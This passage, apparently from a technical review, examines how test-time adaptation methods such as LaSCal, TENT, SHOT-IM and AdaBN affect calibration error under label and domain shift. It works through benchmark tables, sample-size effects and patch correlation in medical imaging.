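In 2024 the same group turned this into a correction, *LaSCal*, which chooses the temperature with the lowest estimated class-wise calibration error on the unlabelled target images. The next table gives the squared class-wise error, multiplied by 100 and summed over the classes, so the figures aren't comparable with ordinary ECE. In every row, some classes were rarer than others in the source, but all were equally common in the target. EM-BCTS is an earlier method for label shift that calibrates on labelled source data.

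| Dataset | Uncorrected | Source temperature | TransCal | EM-BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 70.5 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife camera images | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal was the best method or close to it on all four datasets, but its only large lead was on CIFAR-100. Its temperature there was much higher than the other methods', and Popordanoska and colleagues suspect their search procedure caused this. With 100 classes, a very high temperature moves every predicted probability towards 1%. Because the classes are equally common, those predictions are well calibrated even if they give almost no information about the individual image, so part of the lead may not be useful in practice.

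Temperature scaling also cannot correct for some changes in prevalence. In the tuberculosis example, both probabilities need to fall, from 0.80 to 0.29 and from 0.20 to 0.02, but a temperature can only move both towards 0.5 or both away from it. If the developer minimises the squared error, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. LaSCal's estimate would reveal the miscalibration, but the developer would need the class weights to correct it.

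The medical evidence for LaSCal covers its estimate of calibration error, not its correction. Popordanoska and colleagues trained a network on Camelyon17 patches with five healthy patches for every tumour patch, then varied the target from that ratio to one healthy patch for every four with tumour. The estimated error stayed close to the true one, though it became less certain as the shift grew. With 1,000 samples the estimate was too high, and they suggest that about 4,000 are needed. Source and target came from the same hospitals, so the experiment didn't test a change in both prevalence and staining. On the reviews and wildlife images, where the class proportions and the inputs both changed, LaSCal still did better than a temperature fitted on source data.

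### ECE before and after adaptation

Few studies report ECE before and after adaptation on medical images. Kim, Lee and Cho adapted their tuberculosis classifier to each of the six new hospitals with a modified version of SHOT, but their main metrics were AUROC and the F1 score, neither of which measures calibration. The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

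Calibration would be worth checking there, because the modified method gives the label "tuberculosis" to the half of the images that look most like it, and at one hospital only 8% of the images showed the disease. Other parts of the loss reduce the share of positive predictions, but they don't guarantee that the probabilities are at the right level. Kim, Lee and Cho also tested on randomly reduced sets to deal with the imbalance, and ECE on such sets wouldn't measure calibration on a hospital's real mix of patients.

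*CF-NODE* (2026), which adapts predictions about diabetic eye disease, avoids entropy minimisation because it may reinforce a confident but wrong grade. The method works from a single image and leaves the network unchanged, so one unusual patient can't affect the predictions for the next.

The main recent source of calibration figures is Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*. They compared 16 adaptation methods with no adaptation, using five networks and 2,958 runs. One group of tests moved a tumour classifier to each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. Another moved a classifier of colorectal tissue, with nine classes, to a separate group of patients. The table gives the average changes for some of the methods:

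| Method | What it does | Change in AUROC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | Updates each class's typical features from confident target predictions | −0.134 | +19.9 points |
| LAME | Makes the predictions for similar images more alike | 0.000 | +2.7 points |
| ROID | Updates the network with weights that favour confident and varied predictions | −0.039 | +2.0 points |
| AdaBN | Replaces the normalisation statistics | −0.016 | +1.0 point |
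| TENT | Minimises entropy | +0.001 | 0.0 points |
| COME | Minimises entropy more cautiously | +0.001 | 0.0 points |
| SICL | Rescales confidence by testing changes of style | 0.000 | −0.1 points |

None of the 16 methods lowered average ECE by more than 0.1 points. T3A and LAME, which leave the network unchanged, raised it the most, so adapting only the final predictions doesn't keep calibration from getting worse.

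AdaBN probably raised ECE by more than the small average increase on the networks it can change. Three of the five networks were transformers, and AdaBN left their explanations (maps of the image regions behind each prediction) unchanged. If it also left their probabilities unchanged, the average increase for the two convolutional networks was about two points. On corrupted photographs, by contrast, AdaBN had lowered ECE substantially.

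TENT's result is only weak evidence that it preserves calibration. TENT made one update per batch at its recommended settings, and AUROC hardly moved either, so it may have changed the model very little. The test did not include the long training that made TENT overconfident on CIFAR-100-C. Calibration could also have improved at some hospitals and worsened at others, leaving an average change of zero.

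Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which ECE rose by more than five points while AUROC changed by less than 0.02. Someone monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the rise in calibration error in all of them. LAME accounted for 31 of these runs and T3A for 20, or about 18% and 11% of the 174 runs that each method had. All the other methods together accounted for the remaining three.

These figures combine the two tissue datasets, and five-sixths of the runs come from Camelyon17. They are therefore weak evidence about colorectal tissue on its own, and no evidence about X-rays, mammograms or retinal images. The figures are also reported as changes, without starting values, so it isn't clear how much miscalibration there was to remove. Eastwood and colleagues give ECE values for Camelyon17 before and after adaptation with different amounts of unlabelled target data.

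## How does calibration error change as the unlabelled target set grows?

On tissue patches from new hospitals, ten unlabelled images removed most of the calibration error that adaptation could remove. Tens of thousands more images reduced the error by a few more points. But a larger target set usually also means more training, and in several tests more training on the same images raised ECE.

### From ten patches to more than 30,000

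Eastwood and colleagues adapted a network from one Camelyon17 hospital to each of the other four, using between 5 and more than 15,000 unlabelled patches per class. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Method | 5 per class | 50 per class | 500 per class | All (over 15,000 per class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8%, 40.8% | 55.8%, 40.8% | 55.8%, 40.8% | 55.8%, 40.8% |
| AdaBN | 82.6%, 14.7% | 83.7%, 13.7% | 83.9%, 13.5% | 84.0%, 13.5% |
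| Pseudo-labelling | 82.5%, 14.2% | 83.6%, 13.8% | 85.0%, 13.0% | 90.6%, 8.8% |
| SHOT-IM | 82.6%, 13.8% | 83.7%, 13.8% | 86.4%, 11.9% | 89.9%, 9.7% |
| Feature Restoration | 84.6%, 12.9% | 86.0%, 12.1% | 89.0%, 9.7% | 89.5%, 9.8% |
| BUFR | 84.5%, 12.8% | 87.0%, 11.1% | 89.1%, 9.7% | 89.7%, 9.6% |

AdaBN, which only replaces the normalisation statistics, cut ECE from 40.8% to 14.7% with ten patches. Adding all the other patches lowered it to 13.5%. That further 1.2-point drop is uncertain, because ECE with ten patches had a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs.

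The methods that retrain the network gained more from extra patches. BUFR, which restores the source features starting with the early layers, had nearly reached its lowest ECE at 500 patches per class. SHOT-IM, which rewards confident and varied predictions, did not improve its ECE between 5 and 50 patches per class, but its ECE then fell by about two points at each step. Pseudo-labelling improved mostly after 500 patches per class and ended with the lowest ECE of all.

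The unadapted network has the same ECE in every column, which suggests that the test images stayed the same. If so, the fall in ECE isn't a measurement error caused by testing on a growing adaptation set.

More data lowered ECE by making the networks right more often, not by making them more cautious. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, these are the changes in percentage points between the smallest and largest target sets:

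| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | +1.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | +8.1 | +2.7 | −5.4 |
| SHOT-IM | +7.3 | +3.2 | −4.1 |
| Feature Restoration | +4.9 | +1.8 | −3.1 |
| BUFR | +5.2 | +2.0 | −3.2 |

Confidence rose for every method, but it was already about 96% or 97% with ten patches, so it had little room to rise. With all the patches, SHOT-IM had an error rate of 10.1% and an ECE of 9.7%, so its average confidence was almost 100%. Its ECE was still much lower than the unadapted model's 40.8%. On a harder task with lower starting confidence, the same method's confidence could rise more than its accuracy.

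The small sets were also better balanced than a hospital could expect from unlabelled data, because choosing exactly five tumour patches and five healthy ones requires labels. If 5% of a hospital's patches contain tumour, ten random patches will include no tumour about 60% of the time.

### Batch size, distinct images and updates

"More data" can mean larger batches, more distinct images in total, or more updates to the network. Batch size is the number of images a method uses for one estimate or one update. A developer can increase the number of updates without limit by reusing the same images.

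All three changed in the Camelyon17 tests. The usual settings of Eastwood and colleagues were a batch size of 256 and 150 passes over the target data, which would give SHOT-IM these numbers:

| Patches per class | Distinct patches | Patches in a full batch | Updates in 150 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 256 | 600 |
| Over 15,000 | Over 30,000 | 256 | Over 17,000 |

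SHOT-IM's ECE stayed at 13.8% between 10 and 100 patches, where the number of updates was also constant. It fell only when the numbers of patches and updates both grew, so the improvement could be due to the new patches, the longer training, or both. A fairer test would fix the number of updates and vary only the number of distinct patches.

### How many images do the statistics need?

AdaBN makes no training updates, so extra images only make its normalisation statistics more precise. The average of n independent values has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one value. This error is 0.32σ for 10 values, 0.10σ for 100 and 0.03σ for 1,000, so the benefit of each further image shrinks quickly.

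Normalisation layers need fewer images than this suggests, because they also average over positions within each image. A layer that produces a 24 by 24 grid supplies 576 values per image. Neighbouring positions are usually similar, so these values are equivalent to fewer than 576 independent ones, but even ten images can give a usable estimate.

Nado and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C photographs with the strongest corruptions, recomputing the statistics for each batch. A batch of 100 images worked well, and larger batches improved the Brier score only marginally. They found a similar trend on ImageNet-C. Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, these results don't show the batch size at which ECE stops improving.

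They also computed the statistics from the first 500 images of each corrupted set and reused them for all later images. Performance fell only slightly. A developer could therefore compute the statistics from one batch collected at a new site and reuse them to classify images one at a time, as long as the shift stays the same.

NEO, which re-centres a network's final features, keeps a running average over all the images it has processed, so batch size should hardly matter. Murphy and colleagues confirmed this by adapting a medium-sized transformer to 512 ImageNet-C images and testing it on the rest. Accuracy was between 56.9% and 57.0% for every batch size from 1 to 64.

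The number of distinct images made more difference. Adapting to a single image raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but images beyond the first 64 added little. Murphy and colleagues report ECE only for whole datasets, so it isn't clear whether NEO's confidence levels off as quickly as its accuracy.

A running average is also a disadvantage when the shift changes, because old images still affect it. NEO has a second version for this case, which gives each new batch a fixed weight. After eight batches of 64 images, the average has moved only 34% of the way to its new value with a weight of 0.05, but 99.6% of the way with a weight of 0.5. Accuracy was 54.4% with the lower weight and 56.6% with the higher one, so relying on a few recent batches worked better here than relying on a long history.

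### More updates on the same images

The opposite experiment keeps the images fixed and trains for longer. On CIFAR-100-C, SHOT-IM's ECE was 19 points higher after 150 passes than during a single pass. Eastwood and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10-C, where the differences were smaller. Each cell again gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Method | Single-pass test | Main test (150 passes for methods that train) |
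|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 80.3%, 12.1% | 80.4%, 11.2% |
| SHOT-IM | 83.2%, 10.9% | 85.4%, 14.6% |
| TENT | 81.8%, 11.5% | 86.6%, 12.8% |
| Feature Restoration | 85.9%, 9.5% | 87.2%, 11.3% |

All three methods that train the network became more accurate but worse calibrated. Feature Restoration has no entropy term, so longer training can raise ECE even when the loss doesn't directly reward confidence.

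AdaBN is a useful check because it has nothing to train. Its ECE still differed between the two tests, by about one point on CIFAR-10-C and by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C (10.0% against 12.5%), although its accuracy was almost the same. This may be because the single-pass test scored each batch as it arrived. The small increases for TENT and Feature Restoration on CIFAR-10-C could come partly from the way the tests were run, but SHOT-IM's 19-point increase on CIFAR-100-C is much too large to explain this way.

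In ordinary test-time adaptation, every update uses new images, so the numbers of images and updates rise together. Nam and colleagues found the threefold rise in TENT's calibration error in this setting. They kept the type of noise fixed and measured ECE over a moving window of the stream. ECE rose steadily as the network became overconfident, even though the images were new.

This is compatible with the tests in which one pass of TENT lowered ECE. Those tests compared an adapted network with an unadapted one, while Nam and colleagues compared the early and late stages of adaptation. TENT replaces the normalisation statistics starting with the first batch, which can improve calibration immediately, and later updates can then reverse some of that improvement.

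Keeping the noise fixed mattered because ECE can change along a stream even if the network doesn't. Nam and colleagues also ran an unadapted network through 15 corruptions in turn. Its ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images but fluctuated widely in between. The reliability diagrams at the two ends looked very different, so similar ECEs came from different calibration errors.

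A longer stream is also more likely to contain several shifts, and no single mean and variance can be right for both dark and bright images. When Nado and colleagues combined up to 19 kinds of corruption in the same data, batch statistics still gave better results than the stored source statistics, but worse results than with one kind of corruption at a time.

### Shifted characters with few examples

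Eastwood and colleagues published only accuracy for the smaller EMNIST-DA target sets. The dataset has 47 classes, so 5 examples per class is 235 images and 400 per class is 18,800.

| Method | 5 per class | 50 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to match means and variances | 49.3% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Training to match correlations too | 55.4% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| SHOT-IM | 48.3% | 54.7% | 73.4% |
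| Feature Restoration | 50.8% | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| BUFR | 78.0% | 84.9% | 86.2% |

These gains must come from more distinct characters, more updates, or both, because batch size can't explain them. At a batch size of 256, the smallest target set already fills most of a batch, so each update uses nearly as many images as it would with the full set.

Matching means and variances gained almost nothing from 80 times as many images. These summaries leave out too much of the shift, and estimating them more precisely doesn't add what is missing. Correlations contain more information but need more data, because a network with 128 features has 128 variances and 8,128 pairwise correlations.

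BUFR was more accurate with 235 images than any other method in this comparison was with all 18,800, probably because it mainly changes the early layers. A method that can change every layer freely can fit a few hundred images in many ways, most of which won't help with new images. BUFR keeps most of what the later layers learned from the source data, so it has less to learn from the target data.

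SHOT-IM's ECE on the smaller sets can only be inferred from its error rate. In the main comparison, its ECE on EMNIST-DA almost equalled its error rate, because its confidence was close to 1 on every answer. If its confidence was just as high with 5 examples per class, its ECE would have been about 52%, compared with about 27% with 400. The 52% figure may be too high, because SHOT-IM's ECE on Camelyon17 was more than three points below its error rate with only ten patches. The same inference doesn't work for BUFR, whose confidence on EMNIST-DA was well below 1.

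### Errors that remain with unlimited data

More images reduce chance errors in an estimate. They don't help if the method estimates the wrong quantity.

The toy instrument from the first section, whose new version adds 2 to every reading, shows the difference. Subtracting the average target reading restores the old rule completely if that average falls between 1.5 and 2.5. The table gives the chance of this happening:

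| Readings used for the average | Classes equally common | 90% of objects positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

When the classes are equally common, the true average is 2, and a hundred readings are enough to estimate it. When 90% of the objects are positive, the true average is 2.8. A small sample sometimes gives a lower average by chance, and the correction then works. A large sample reliably gives about 2.8, so the method is wrong more consistently as the sample grows.

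An entropy loss has a similar limit, because more images make the direction of its update more certain without making it correct. In the earlier example of ten patches with a correct tumour probability of 0.7, the loss still pushed every score up by 0.18. The average push would be the same with 10,000 such patches.

Better statistics also cannot supply features that the network never learned. Nado and colleagues tested ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs selected because a standard network misclassifies them. With target statistics, a different network's accuracy rose only from 1.80% to 1.87%, so the fall in its ECE from 40.7% to 29.0% means that it had become less confident.

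### A bound for the expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues have a theoretical result on sample size for their expectation consistency loss, which compares the estimated chance of a correct answer on source and target images in each confidence bin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating this loss from a finite sample is at most

C × √( ln(2BK/δ) × Σⱼ wⱼ (1/tⱼ + 1/sⱼ) )

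B is the number of bins, K is the number of classes and C is an unspecified constant. Bin j holds tⱼ target examples and sⱼ source examples, and wⱼ is the bin's share of the target predictions.

The bound follows because the average in a bin with n examples has a sampling error of at most about 1/√n, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, and the loss averages these errors over the bins.

The sum becomes simpler if the source and target examples fill the bins in the same proportions. Each bin's share is tⱼ/nₜ, where nₜ is the total number of target examples, so each bin adds 1/nₜ to the target part of the sum. With nₛ source examples in total, the bound is then proportional to

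√( B × (1/nₜ + 1/nₛ) )

With 15 bins and 10,000 source examples, this gives:

| Target examples | Size of the bound, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 |
| Unlimited | 0.039 |

Increasing the target set from 100 to 1,000 examples cuts the bound by two thirds, but increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts it by about a quarter, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the source examples. A developer would need more than 37,500 source examples to bring the bound below 0.02, however many target images were available.

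These values are useful for comparing sample sizes, but they aren't predicted errors. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, including the logarithm alone would make each about three times as large. The bound also covers the worst case. In a simulation with only 400 points each from source and target, where the simplified formula gives 0.27, the method still reduced calibration error.

A strong shift can make the source part of the sum much larger. Suppose half of the target predictions fall into a bin that contains only ten source examples, because the network's confidence is rarely that low on source data. That bin alone adds 0.5/10 = 0.05 to the sum, so the bound can't fall below 0.22 (again up to constants), even with unlimited target images and thousands of source examples in other bins.

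The bound applies to the error in estimating the loss, not to ECE. The loss is computed using estimates of correctness that come from source labels. If those estimates are too optimistic on the target, a larger target sample makes the measured loss more precise but leaves the network overconfident.

The same loss shows why many small batches aren't equivalent to one large one. Suppose the true difference in every bin is zero, and the estimated chances within a bin have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 images from each setting and 15 bins, each bin holds about seven images from each setting, and sampling noise alone produces an average difference of about 0.09. With 10,000 images from each setting, it produces about 0.009.

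Splitting the 10,000 images into 100 batches and averaging their losses would still give about 0.09, because absolute differences can't cancel out. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running averages for each bin across batches. They prove that updates based on their reformulated loss are correct on average even with small batches. That loss gets closer to the original as the number of examples in each bin grows.

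### Many patches from a few patients

Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so counting them overstates how much adaptation data a hospital has, just as it overstates the precision of a measured ECE. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this situation:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of patches, m is the number per slide and ρ is the correlation between patches from the same slide. If ρ is 0.1 for some internal signal of the network, ten slides give:

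| Patches per slide | Total patches | Effective number for estimating the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 53 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

In this example, ten slides are equivalent to at most 100 independent patches, however many patches are cut from them, and doubling the number of slides raises that limit to 200. A hospital that wants better target statistics would therefore gain more from adding slides of new patients than from cutting more patches from the slides it has.

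The Camelyon17 benchmark has only ten slides per hospital, so the gains that Eastwood and colleagues measured between 10 and 30,000 patches came from sampling the same few slides more thoroughly. These gains don't indicate how many patients' slides a hospital would need.
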